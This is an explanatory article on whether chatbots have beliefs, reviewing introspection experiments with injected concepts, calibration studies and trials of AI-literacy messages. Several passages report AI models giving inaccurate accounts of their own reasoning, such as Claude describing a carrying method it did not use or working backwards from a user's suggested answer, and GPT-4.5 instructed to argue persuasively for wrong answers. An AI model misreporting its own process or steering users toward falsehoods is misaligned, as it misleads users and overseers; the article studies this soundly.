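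Lindsey found a more natural use of the same ability. He inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense. When asked about it, the model normally said the word was an accident. If he also inserted the pattern for "bread" into the model's activations before that point, the model tended to say it had meant to write the word. So whether the model claimed to have intended a word depended partly on its earlier activations, not only on the text.

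### Does the model know what it has noticed?

Later work has reproduced the basic result in openly available models, but makes it look more modest. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested 821 concepts in two very large models. At the best layers, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 54 percent of coherent trials and Llama 3.1 405B in 32 percent, with no false alarms in 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. The models named the right concept much less often, in at most 14 percent of trials for Qwen and 13 percent for Llama.

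When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75 percent of the time, whatever the researchers had inserted. If it had partly read the inserted concept, its wrong guesses should have been related to it, such as "cake" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without identifying it, and then fill in a likely word. They compare this with an influential psychological account from 1977, in which people sense that something has influenced them and then invent a plausible explanation.

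Singh and colleagues doubt that the models can detect even that their activations have changed. They added a third kind of trial, in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had passed the original test, often reported an injected thought here too. They still couldn't tell a manipulated prompt from changed activations when the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as an explicit option. The models seem to be responding to something real, but their reports of an injected thought don't show that their activations were changed.

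Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment on conflicting beliefs. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had given a model prompts that contradicted facts it knew, for example by claiming that the capital of France is Rome rather than Paris. They measured how strongly the model's activations favoured each city, sorted the results into three groups, and asked the model to predict the group after seeing examples. Llama 3 70B predicted the group for the true answer correctly 46 percent of the time, which looks like some awareness of its own conflicting beliefs. But a simple classifier was right 50 percent of the time, even though Singh and colleagues showed it only the initial numbers for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and it had no access to the conflict. Perhaps well-known places produce different conflicts from obscure ones, and both the model and the classifier used that difference.

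*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that detecting an injection involves more than a nudge towards "yes". It traces the process in Gemma 3 27B, where one set of components produces the answer "no" by default. An injected pattern activates other components in earlier layers, which suppress the first set. Many different patterns can start this process, so a single direction for agreement doesn't explain it. This is a real internal check, but it doesn't answer Singh and colleagues' objection, because the same components might also respond to an odd prompt.

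In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) inserted one of nine concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a Qwen model and found that the model's later activations carried information about which concept they had inserted. Lederman and Mahowald reply that inserting a concept makes related words more likely anyway, so the result may not show that the model recognized it. Together, the experiments suggest that models can detect an anomaly to a limited extent, and give weaker evidence that they can identify its cause.

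### Explaining how it did a sum

Claude said it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, but researchers found that it had used two parallel paths instead. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating human-written explanations, but had to work out its own method of doing arithmetic during training. Nothing in that training would have made the explanation match the method.

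The explanation is therefore inaccurate and fails Lindsey's first condition. However, this is a single example, and the method misses much of a model's computation, so it could have missed a faint trace of carrying. Other cases also suggest that Claude's explanations can be false. Claude claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, but Anthropic could find no sign of a calculation. When a user suggested an answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to it. Claude can also explain its steps accurately, though a true explanation can look no more convincing than a false one. When it explained how it found the square root of 0.64, its activations did contain the intermediate step of finding the square root of 64.

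When Claude replies "I don't know", the reply has an internal cause, but that cause may be how unfamiliar a name is rather than whether Claude has the answer. A group of components inclines Claude to decline to answer by default, and a familiar name such as Michael Jordan switches this group off. When Anthropic activated the components for familiar names, Claude confidently stated that Michael Batkin, an unknown person, plays chess. Claude also makes up answers like this without any intervention when it recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person.

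Some models can explain their choices accurately after suitable training. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained models to make choices using random weights for different features, as a buyer might weigh price against size. The models then reported those weights accurately. They couldn't have guessed the weights from how people usually choose, because the weights were random. Plunkett and colleagues note that the models may have been reporting stored facts about themselves instead of observing their decisions as they made them.

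People often invent explanations of their own behaviour too, so an inaccurate explanation doesn't show that a system has no beliefs. Claude represented the sum correctly even though it described its method wrongly.

### Why "I have no beliefs" is weak evidence

If a chatbot writes "I have no beliefs", the sentence counts as evidence only if the chatbot would be less likely to write it if it did have beliefs. The usual measure is a ratio:

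strength = P(denial, if it has no beliefs) / P(denial, if it has beliefs)

Suppose developers train an assistant so thoroughly to deny having beliefs that it does so 95 percent of the time whether or not it has any. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.95 = 1, so a listener who thought the chances were even before hearing the denial should still think so afterwards. The same applies to a chatbot that says it does have beliefs, because people often write about what they believe, and a model trained on their text could produce such sentences whether or not they were true of it.

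Training affects these self-descriptions. Macar and colleagues suspected that assistant training teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states. They removed the direction in Gemma 3 27B's activations that is associated with refusing requests. The model's detection rate for inserted concepts then rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, and its false alarm rate rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. Models also detected substantially more insertions after further training on pairs of replies in which the preferred reply affirmed having thoughts and internal states. The models were therefore able to report some internal states that they had originally denied having.

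A model's reports about its internal states are not necessarily more honest before assistant training. Before that training, Gemma claimed to detect an inserted thought in about 40 percent of trials, whether or not there was one. Another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, first detected inserted thoughts reliably when developers trained it to favour some replies over others. The training that makes models too ready to deny having inner states also seems to stop them from claiming such states at random.

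A prompt can have a similar effect. The Qwen model that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues studied usually denied that anyone had inserted a concept, although its middle layers carried a clear signal of it. When its prompt included a document arguing that AI can introspect, its sensitivity to insertions rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

Steering a model's activations can produce false self-descriptions as well as true ones. Lederman and Mahowald inserted a concept into the larger Qwen model they tested, at one of the best settings for detection, and asked it control questions. In 29 percent of its answers to one question, it claimed to feel as though it had hands, and 16 percent of its answers to another affirmed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. The model reported real injections more often, but the control results show how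 easily a change in activations can produce a sincere-sounding claim.

None of these studies tested the statement "I have no beliefs." The statement also doesn't specify which kind of belief the chatbot lacks. If belief means having an internal representation, researchers can examine the model's activations, which are better evidence than its denial.

### What a user can learn by asking

A user can learn something by asking a well-calibrated model "How sure are you?", but almost nothing if the model's answer is always 95 percent. Users can test a model's calibration by asking it several questions whose answers they already know, including some difficult ones, and seeing whether its stated confidence drops when it is wrong. Low confidence is usually a good reason to check an answer, but high confidence is a poor reason to skip the check, especially if the model is small.

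Asking a question again in several new conversations is a better way to see what else the model might have answered than asking it for a list of possibilities. Kirchhof and colleagues found that, on one set of questions, summaries of 20 sampled answers included the true answer 76 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the model's usual answer. Different answers suggest that the model is guessing, but it can still give the same wrong answer each time if it learned a mistake.

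A model's answer to "Why did you give that answer?" is more useful as a justification than as an account of how the model reached its answer. Claude said it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1. That was wrong about what Claude had done, but carrying the 1 is a valid way to show that the sum is 95, and anyone can check it. A doctor can likewise check a chatbot's reasons for a diagnosis against the patient's notes without assuming that those reasons led to the diagnosis.

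A user who wants to know what influenced an answer can test this by changing the question. Someone who tells a chatbot that they love a flat and then asks whether the rent is fair may wonder whether their enthusiasm affected the reply. The chatbot's assurance that it didn't is weak evidence. Asking again in several new conversations, with the same details but without the enthusiasm, is a much better test.

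## How well do people judge when a chatbot is right?

People often judge chatbot answers poorly. In the most detailed study so far, readers who saw an answer with its explanation did only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and they usually overestimated how often the answers were right. People can judge a model's answers well without deciding whether it has beliefs in any of the three senses. But surveys about what happens inside a chatbot involve all three senses, usually without separating them.

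### What people think happens inside

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults about AI. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, analysed their published data, including the answers to a question about what a chatbot does when it responds:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| It looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| It guesses what words should come next, based on patterns it learned | 28% |
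| It follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| A person in the background writes the answer | 6% |

Regular users did no better. Among them, 44 percent chose the database and 27 percent chose the next words.

The survey counts the next-word answer as correct, so the 28 percent are people who accept the simplification that schools and universities teach. Someone who knew that Claude 3.5 Haiku reached "Austin" partly through an intermediate step about Texas would still have had no better option, because the other three answers describe a language model less accurately. Some chatbots also search the web, though, and a few of the people who chose the database may have had that in mind.

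Mishra suspects that the database idea leads people to trust answers too much. This is plausible, because a database with no entry for someone's birthday doesn't make one up. But the analysis doesn't compare how much the two groups trust chatbots. The survey also tested whether people knew what AI "hallucinations" are, which is closer to the practical problem. Of the whole sample, 51 percent knew that they are things the system makes up, 21 percent thought the term meant that AI creates images in its mind, and 18 percent thought it meant that too many questions had overwhelmed the system. Users (49 percent) were no more likely than non-users (52 percent) to know the right meaning.

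*What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults, found that 44 percent had heard a lot about chatbots, up from 28 percent in 2024. About three in ten named chatbots as the first technology that AI brings to mind, while 8 percent named robots or science fiction. About five in six chatbot users were at least somewhat confident in their ability to use chatbots, but that may only mean that they find it easy to get an answer.

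### Do people think chatbots understand or feel?

*Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025) reports an Elon University survey of 500 American users of language models. Forty percent thought the model they used acted, at least some of the time, as if it understood them, and 39 percent thought it acted as if it could think and reason. Forty-nine percent thought the models were smarter than they themselves were.

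A user can agree that a chatbot "acts as if it understands" and still think that nothing inside the model understands anything, because the phrase describes behaviour. This use is closest to belief as interpretation. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a review which found that people consistently ascribe beliefs, intentions and goals to artificial agents even though they acknowledge that the agents don't have them. So a teacher who hears a pupil say "it thinks the capital is Riga" can't conclude that the pupil misunderstands chatbots.

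Other researchers have studied whether people think language models have experiences, which conscious conviction would require. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* describes a study in which most US participants attributed at least some experience to language models, and those more familiar with AI attributed more. However, *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) points out that someone can call a chatbot conscious without believing it, and that studies such as Colombatto and Fleming's *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (2024) assume users' reports reflect what they really think.

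The features that make a chatbot seem conscious appear to differ partly from those that make it seem accurate. According to *AI models as consciousness attributors*, emotional expression and self-reflection affect whether people see a chatbot as conscious more than apparent knowledge does. Phrases like "I might be wrong" help people judge a chatbot's answers, but they can also make it seem more conscious. *The Embodied Hijack* describes an experiment in which the mental states and the level of intelligence that people attributed to a model predicted their trust in its advice differently. Whether people think chatbots have minds is therefore too coarse a measure of whether they trust chatbots too much.

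### Two ways to misjudge an answer

General attitudes to AI are also a poor guide to how well people judge when a chatbot is right. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans' trust in AI remained low while their use of it grew. Yet 70 percent of users in the Elon survey were satisfied with their model's accuracy, even though 23 percent had at least sometimes made a significant mistake or bad decision by relying on wrong information from a model. To measure how well users judge accuracy, researchers have to ask them about particular answers and then check those answers.

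Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Ana is 80 percent sure of every answer, so her confidence is 20 points too high. Ben is 60 percent sure of every answer, so his average confidence matches the chatbot's accuracy, but he can't tell which 40 answers are wrong. Chloe is 90 percent sure of 50 answers, of which 35 are right, and 70 percent sure of the other 50, of which 25 are right.

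The usual measure of the gap, called expected calibration error, groups a person's judgments by confidence and compares each group with the facts:

error = sum over groups of (share of judgments in the group) × |average confidence − share right|

For Chloe this is 0.5 × |0.9 − 0.7| + 0.5 × |0.7 − 0.5| = 0.20. The second measure, discrimination, is the AUROC used in the probe experiments, computed here from a person's confidence in right and wrong answers. Ties count as half.

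| Reader | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.50 |
| Chloe | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Chloe does a little better than Ana at finding errors. If she checked only the answers she was less sure of, she would catch 25 of the 40 errors.

The calibration error also depends on the chatbot. If a new version got 90 of the 100 answers right, Ana's estimate of 80 percent would be 10 points too low, even though she had learned nothing. A more accurate chatbot can therefore reduce people's overconfidence without making them better at spotting its remaining mistakes.

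### What readers miss

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues used both measures to compare models' confidence with their readers' confidence. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered difficult multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. For multiple choice, a model's internal confidence was the probability it gave to its chosen letter relative to the other letters, much like the probability of "TRUE" in the Riga example. For trivia, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence.

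The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with the model's answer, usually accompanied by an explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. They never saw the model's internal confidence. The results were:

| Measure | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, model | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Calibration error, readers of ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
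| Calibration error, readers of matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| Discrimination, model | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| Discrimination, readers of ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| Discrimination, readers of matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

With ordinary explanations, readers told right answers from wrong ones about as well as Chloe did. The models' probabilities separated them much better, so the explanations left out information that the models had. The difference in calibration error was large for multiple-choice questions, where readers were mostly overconfident, but small for trivia.

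The researchers chose questions from every level of model confidence, and the models were less accurate on these questions than usual. GPT-4o mini got 63 percent of the selected trivia questions right, compared with 85 percent of a larger sample. A reader who expected its usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. But this can't explain the result for PaLM 2, because the selection lowered its accuracy by only about one percentage point.

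In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words, the short ones had a median of 34, and the shortest gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling which answers were right (0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest). They were, however, less confident after "I am not sure" than after "I am sure".

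The gap narrowed when the wording matched the model's internal confidence. For GPT-3.5, this meant "not sure" up to a probability of 0.65, "somewhat sure" up to 0.75, and "sure" above that. The researchers simulated this matching by showing people the phrases regardless of the model's confidence, then keeping only the judgments where the two matched. They also picked the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data, which makes the method look somewhat better than it is. But averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, discrimination was still 0.649, compared with 0.589 for ordinary explanations.

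Readers who knew better which answers to doubt still didn't answer more questions correctly, because they didn't know enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Doubt is useful mainly to people who can then look the answer up. When participants in the multiple-choice experiments overruled the model, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model had been right on 39 percent of those questions. People who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly were not reliably better at judging the model's answers on it.

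Even perfect communication would leave many errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) finds that models' confidence signals usually score 0.70 to 0.85 at distinguishing right from wrong factual answers. In its simulation with a score of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25 to 5 percent meant discarding 52 percent of the right answers. Adopting a chatbot's stated confidence would not fully solve the problem either. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) finds that current models are overconfident on average.

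### Do explanations from a reasoning model help?

The closest newer study is by Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They used answers from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. Five groups of 25 people saw different material:

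| Shown with the question | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and the model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and a summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments on both sides really help. The table supports the first claim for the one-sided argument, which raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, but not for the full reasoning, which raised acceptance of right answers and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so differences of a few points could easily be chance, and even the advantage of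 the two-sided arguments needs a larger test.

Participants also said whether the explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They found the one-sided argument helpful 83 percent of the time and the full reasoning only 56.5 percent. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written the argument after seeing the answer, so it couldn't have been a record of how R1 reached the answer.

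People can also doubt a chatbot too much. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants who thought a question would be hard for the chatbot were more likely to reject its correct answer.

### Do people learn from a chatbot's mistakes?

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that people learn how reliable a chatbot is from using it only if someone tells them the right answers. Psychology students answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could. In the first four conversations, the model was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the student. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

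When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, the model that had always been right persuaded them in the fifth conversation 95 percent of the time, and the model that had always been wrong did so 61 percent of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 90 and 89 percent. The students had been unsure about these questions, so they had little reason to resist.

In a later experiment, the model argued for a wrong answer to a question the student had already answered correctly with about 95 percent confidence, which made the model easier to resist. With feedback, students gave in to the previously reliable model 67 percent of the time and to the unreliable one 21 percent of the time. Without feedback, they gave in to the reliable model 38 percent of the time and to the unreliable one 48 percent of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. These results come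 from a model instructed to persuade, unlike the chatbots most people use, and the students had only four conversations to learn from.

Even without feedback, the students' knowledge of the subject gave them some protection. In the first conversation of the two earlier experiments, before the model had a track record, it persuaded them on questions they felt sure about 84 percent of the time when it argued for the truth and 57 percent when it argued for a falsehood. But people often ask a chatbot about things they don't know, and Jones and colleagues note that feedback on financial or dietary advice may come late, while some historical and political questions never get a clear answer.

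The students who learned to distrust the unreliable model did so after seeing it get four answers wrong, without any lesson on how language models work.

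## Does telling people that models lack beliefs help them judge answers?

No published experiment appears to have tested this message directly by comparing a group told that chatbots have no beliefs with a group told nothing, to see how well each separated right answers from wrong ones. The nearest experiments tested explanations of how models work, warnings, reminders that a chatbot is not human, expressions of doubt, and lessons on AI. Several of these interventions made people rely on AI less, but fewer made them better at telling which answers were right. The experiments didn't separate the three senses of belief. They measured what people did with an answer after hearing a message, regardless of how they understood the message.

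### A text that says ChatGPT does not think

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, came closest to testing the message. They randomly gave 19 of 36 Estonian students in their last year of school a text explaining that ChatGPT predicts the next word and "does not think or experience the world like humans do". The text also covered prompts, made-up facts and the confident tone of wrong answers, with screenshots of real mistakes. The other 17 read only its introduction, which listed ChatGPT's strengths. All the students then worked on eight maths puzzles, saw an answer from ChatGPT for each one and decided whether to use it. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

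| Decision | Introduction only | Full text |
|---|---|---|
| Used a right answer | 80.9% | 63.2% |
| Used a wrong answer | 55.9% | 48.7% |

The fall in the use of wrong answers could easily be chance, but the larger fall in the use of right answers was statistically significant. Students who read only the introduction used right answers 25 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 14.5 points for those who read the full text. Puppart and Aru did not test whether these two gaps differ, and the sample is very small, but these results don't suggest that the text made students better judges.

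The value of such a text also depends on how often the chatbot is right. If a is the share of its answers that are right, then:

good decisions = a × (share of right answers used) + (1 − a) × (share of wrong answers rejected)

If half the chatbot's answers are right, as in the experiment, this gives 62.5 percent for the introduction and about 57 percent for the full text. If 90 percent are right, it gives 77 and 62 percent. By this calculation, the full text would improve decisions only if the chatbot were right less than about 29 percent of the time. This is only a rough guide, because it assumes that the rates at which students use right and wrong answers would not change with the chatbot's accuracy.

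The students rejected ChatGPT's wrong answers 69 times, but then chose the right answer from four options only 22 times, not much better than guessing. On one puzzle, ChatGPT's working gave an object a weight of minus 200 grams, and 19 of the 36 students still used its answer. They could have caught that mistake without having any view on whether ChatGPT thinks. Students who took longer to decide used fewer of its wrong answers, but also fewer of its right ones.

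### A video about next-word prediction

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports two larger experiments on American adults with little technical background. The researchers randomly assigned people to watch one of three short videos or none. In the "machines" video, the narrator explains that language models "simply predict what word comes next". Another video presents models as useful tools, and the third presents them as caring companions.

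In the first experiment, 470 people rated how far models have 40 mental capacities. The machines video didn't lower these ratings, some of which were already near the bottom of the scale. In the second experiment, with 604 people, a group of five capacities that included "holding beliefs" averaged about 2.2 on a seven-point scale, while a group that included "knowing things" averaged 5.2. If "holding beliefs" scored close to its group's average, most participants already doubted that models have beliefs, and telling them so would have added little. They were much more willing to accept that models know things. Many philosophers think that knowing something involves believing it, so the participants may have understood "belief" as something closer to conscious conviction.

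Participants in the second experiment also answered eight hard questions with the help of a fictional chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's responses were right. Half contradicted themselves, including some of the right responses and some of the wrong ones. For example, one response stated that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, but also that the government had completely banned diving there.

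The machines video made no difference to how often people agreed with Theta overall (75.1 percent, against 75.8 percent with no video). It did make them warier of contradictions, as they agreed with 57 percent of the self-contradictory responses, compared with 62 percent across all groups. This wariness is useful, but it couldn't help people find the right answers in this experiment, because right and wrong responses contradicted themselves equally often. The video might help more with real chatbots if they contradict themselves more often when they are wrong.

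The video also did not reliably lower people's trust in what models write. Compared with people who saw no video, those who watched it felt more positive about language models and more confident that they could get models to do what they want.

### Do people follow advice because they think it comes from a mind?

Telling people that models lack beliefs might improve their judgment if seeing minds in chatbots made them trust chatbots too much. The evidence that it does is weak. Chen and colleagues' companion video led viewers to credit models with more mental capacities, but those viewers agreed with Theta about as often as other participants did.

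In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 American adults how conscious and how intelligent they thought ChatGPT was. The participants also answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, and could change each answer after seeing advice. They thought the advice came from ChatGPT, but it came from earlier participants and was right about 62 percent of the time.

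People who saw ChatGPT as more conscious did not follow its advice more often (the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.10), but people who saw it as more intelligent followed it considerably more. Participants were about as accurate after the advice (63.1 percent correct) as before it (62.7 percent).

These are correlations, so they don't establish how a public message would affect people. But if the links are causal, telling people that a chatbot isn't conscious would hardly change how they use its answers. Persuading them that it is unintelligent would have a larger effect, and would probably make them reject right answers along with wrong ones. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, likewise found that a model's warmth predicted both how much people trusted it and how human it seemed, while its competence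 predicted only trust.

*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment with something like the opposite message. People were told about values that an AI might have, and they then relied on it less when writing. Writing tasks have no single right answer, so the result is not evidence about accuracy, but it does show that people can become more cautious after hearing that a system has something like opinions.

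### Warnings, reminders and expressions of doubt

Lower trust would be an improvement only if people lost trust mainly in the wrong answers. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) explains that researchers also distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a choice to use an answer. Someone can check an answer without distrusting its source, just as an accountant can add up a column twice without distrusting the calculator. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) argues that checking can be just as routine with chatbots, because users can often compare a fact with another source quickly.

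Experiments on warnings have had mixed results. According to TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau found that urging people to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse. Participants classified geometric shapes with help from an AI whose advice deteriorated, so the result may not apply to chatbots.

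Puppart and Aru describe three more successful attempts. In one, people over-relied on an AI less after reading a short warning that it did worse on unfamiliar data. In another, a five-minute text on AI reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. The third, *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), tested language models, and reminders to verify their answers also reduced both kinds of error. The first warning gave people a condition under which the AI does worse, and the reminders gave them something to do, but telling people that a model has no beliefs gives them neither.

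Reminding people that a chatbot is not human has a clearer effect on their trust than on their judgment. *CompanionSim* (2026) found that chatbots' disclaimers about being an AI made American participants like the chatbots less and lowered their cognitive trust, which is trust based on judging something capable and reliable. The study did not test whether the disclaimers helped people spot wrong answers.

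The legal notices in New York and California have a different purpose. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes an opinion paper in which Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo doubt that such notices prevent emotional attachment. People in relationships with chatbots already know that the chatbots are not human, and some confide in them because they expect a machine not to judge them. The researchers worry that a reminder could distress someone who is already isolated.

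A general statement about beliefs applies to every answer, but a chatbot can also express doubt about particular ones. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), Kim and colleagues (2024) found that people were less likely to accept a wrong answer when it contained words such as "I'm not sure, but...", though the effect depended on the phrasing. Expressing doubt helps only if the doubtful answers are wrong more often, which is why Steyvers and colleagues got better results when the wording matched the model's internal confidence.

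Sources may also help people judge answers. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* reviews research in which explanations raised trust in both right and wrong suggestions, while sources encouraged people to accept right suggestions and reject wrong ones. But *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites evidence that citations can increase trust even when they give an answer little support, so users still have to check the cited source.

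In the Ad Council's *GenAI Study*, a survey of more than 1,500 Americans, the most popular notices mentioned a system's limits without overemphasising them. However, a popular notice doesn't necessarily help people find mistakes.

### Do AI literacy lessons work better?

The most encouraging result comes from a workshop that let pupils practise. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 French pupils aged about 13 to 15, 76 of whom attended the two-hour workshop. It explained how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong. The pupils also practised predicting whether a prompt would work, judging the response, and trying again.

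Two days later, all 116 pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem, and half the prompts left out information the chatbot needed. After using a poor prompt, pupils from the workshop asked a follow-up question 59 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for the others. Their judgments of whether the chatbot was right also depended more on the quality of the prompt, which Clerc and colleagues interpret as better judgment. Their final scores were modestly higher.

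The researchers assigned whole classes by timetable rather than at random, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The pupils also spent part of the workshop practising, so the result can't be credited solely to the explanation of how models work. The students in Estonia read for about four minutes and did no practice.

In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) taught people about AI and prompting, and the model then copied the participants' wrong rankings into its advice less often. But their mistakes still affected the advice, which made both the advice and their final results worse. Asking better questions doesn't stop a model from tending to agree with its users.

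Ayre, Taba and colleagues, in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, tested an animation and a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions, with 592 Australian adults who had not been to university. Both made people less willing to ask riskier questions but did not change their willingness to ask safer ones. This selective caution seems better than general distrust, though the trial measured what people intended to ask, not how well they judged the replies.

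Two studies of AI literacy do not show whether people who know more about AI are better at recognising a wrong answer. Tully and colleagues (2025) found that people with lower AI literacy were more willing to use AI. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes research by Fernandes and colleagues in which users with higher AI literacy overestimated their own performance with ChatGPT more than novices did. The findings are compatible, because people who know more about AI may use it less eagerly and still be too sure of the results.

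*Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) found that AI literacy predicted how students relied on AI, but not how much. Knowledge of the subject may matter more than knowledge of AI. In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025), students who knew more about programming tended to be better at accepting good recommendations and rejecting misleading ones (a correlation of 0.37). Their knowledge seems to have helped them evaluate the recommendations.

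Little evidence therefore supports the European Union's literacy duty. Interface reports no published evidence that any programme, corporate or public, achieves what Article 4 of the AI Act calls for. It points out that employers mostly train staff to be productive, while the law is meant to ensure that they recognise failures and harms. It adds that nobody has a validated way to measure whether training improves understanding. The courses may still work. Clerc and colleagues' workshop is not a counterexample, because they studied schoolchildren and Article 4 covers staff.

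### What might a listener conclude from "it has no beliefs"?

Suppose someone who has been told that models lack beliefs asks a chatbot how long a passport application takes and gets a clear, detailed reply. They could reasonably conclude that the reply needs checking, however well it reads. A colleague who can explain passport applications in detail has probably dealt with one, so fluency is some evidence of knowledge in a person. But a language model can write just as fluently about things it has no information on. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different birthdays for the same man without expressing doubt. The reply would need checking even if models do have beliefs in the representational sense, because those beliefs can be false or out of date.

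A chatbot without beliefs can still be more reliable on some questions than on others, though the listener might conclude that all its answers are equally unreliable. Few people think that a weather app has beliefs, but its forecast for tomorrow is usually better than its forecast for ten days ahead. Similarly, a model is more likely to be right about a fact that appears thousands of times in its training text than about one that appears once. Someone who doubts every answer equally might be right about the model's average accuracy, as Ben was, and still not know which answers to check.

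A chatbot's stated confidence can be informative even if the chatbot has no beliefs, just as a weather app's "80 percent chance of rain" is informative if the app is well calibrated. Whether a chatbot's percentages are useful depends on the model, as the wide range of scores on ConfidenceBench showed. People who are told that models lack beliefs might also conclude that these percentages mean nothing, because a person who claims to be 80 percent sure is describing how strongly they believe something.

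A model can write something that contradicts its own internal representations, which are its beliefs in the representational sense. Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to every question in the logic experiment, although its activations distinguished valid conclusions from invalid ones. A listener who is told that models have no beliefs might also assume that this can't happen, since there would be no beliefs to contradict. That listener then has less reason to reword a question or to ask for the deciding facts one at a time, and both can sometimes recover a right answer.

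Finally, people may take "it has no opinions" to mean that a chatbot is impartial. But a chatbot can be biased without having opinions, just as a bathroom scale can read two kilos too heavy. Puppart and Aru's text warned students that ChatGPT can pick up political bias and gender stereotypes from its training text. The experiment that framed an AI as having values gives some reason for concern, because if people rely less on a system they think has values, they may rely more on one they think has none.

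Nobody knows how often listeners draw each of these conclusions. Researchers could find out by giving one group the sentence about beliefs, a second group a sentence about which topics the chatbot gets wrong, and a third group no message. They would then compare how often each group accepted right and wrong answers, and ask people why.

### "Thinks", "knows" and "lies"

Some researchers would avoid mental words for AI altogether. Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, distinguish statistical pattern-matching from thinking, which they describe as an iterative process grounded in the world. They regard much of today's AI literacy as a product of the confusion it is supposed to correct. If they are right, "the chatbot thinks" is false, not just loose. They are equally critical of people who use the phrase "stochastic parrot" only to deflate hype. They want people who use it to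 specify what is lost when people hand their thinking to a machine, and who is harmed.

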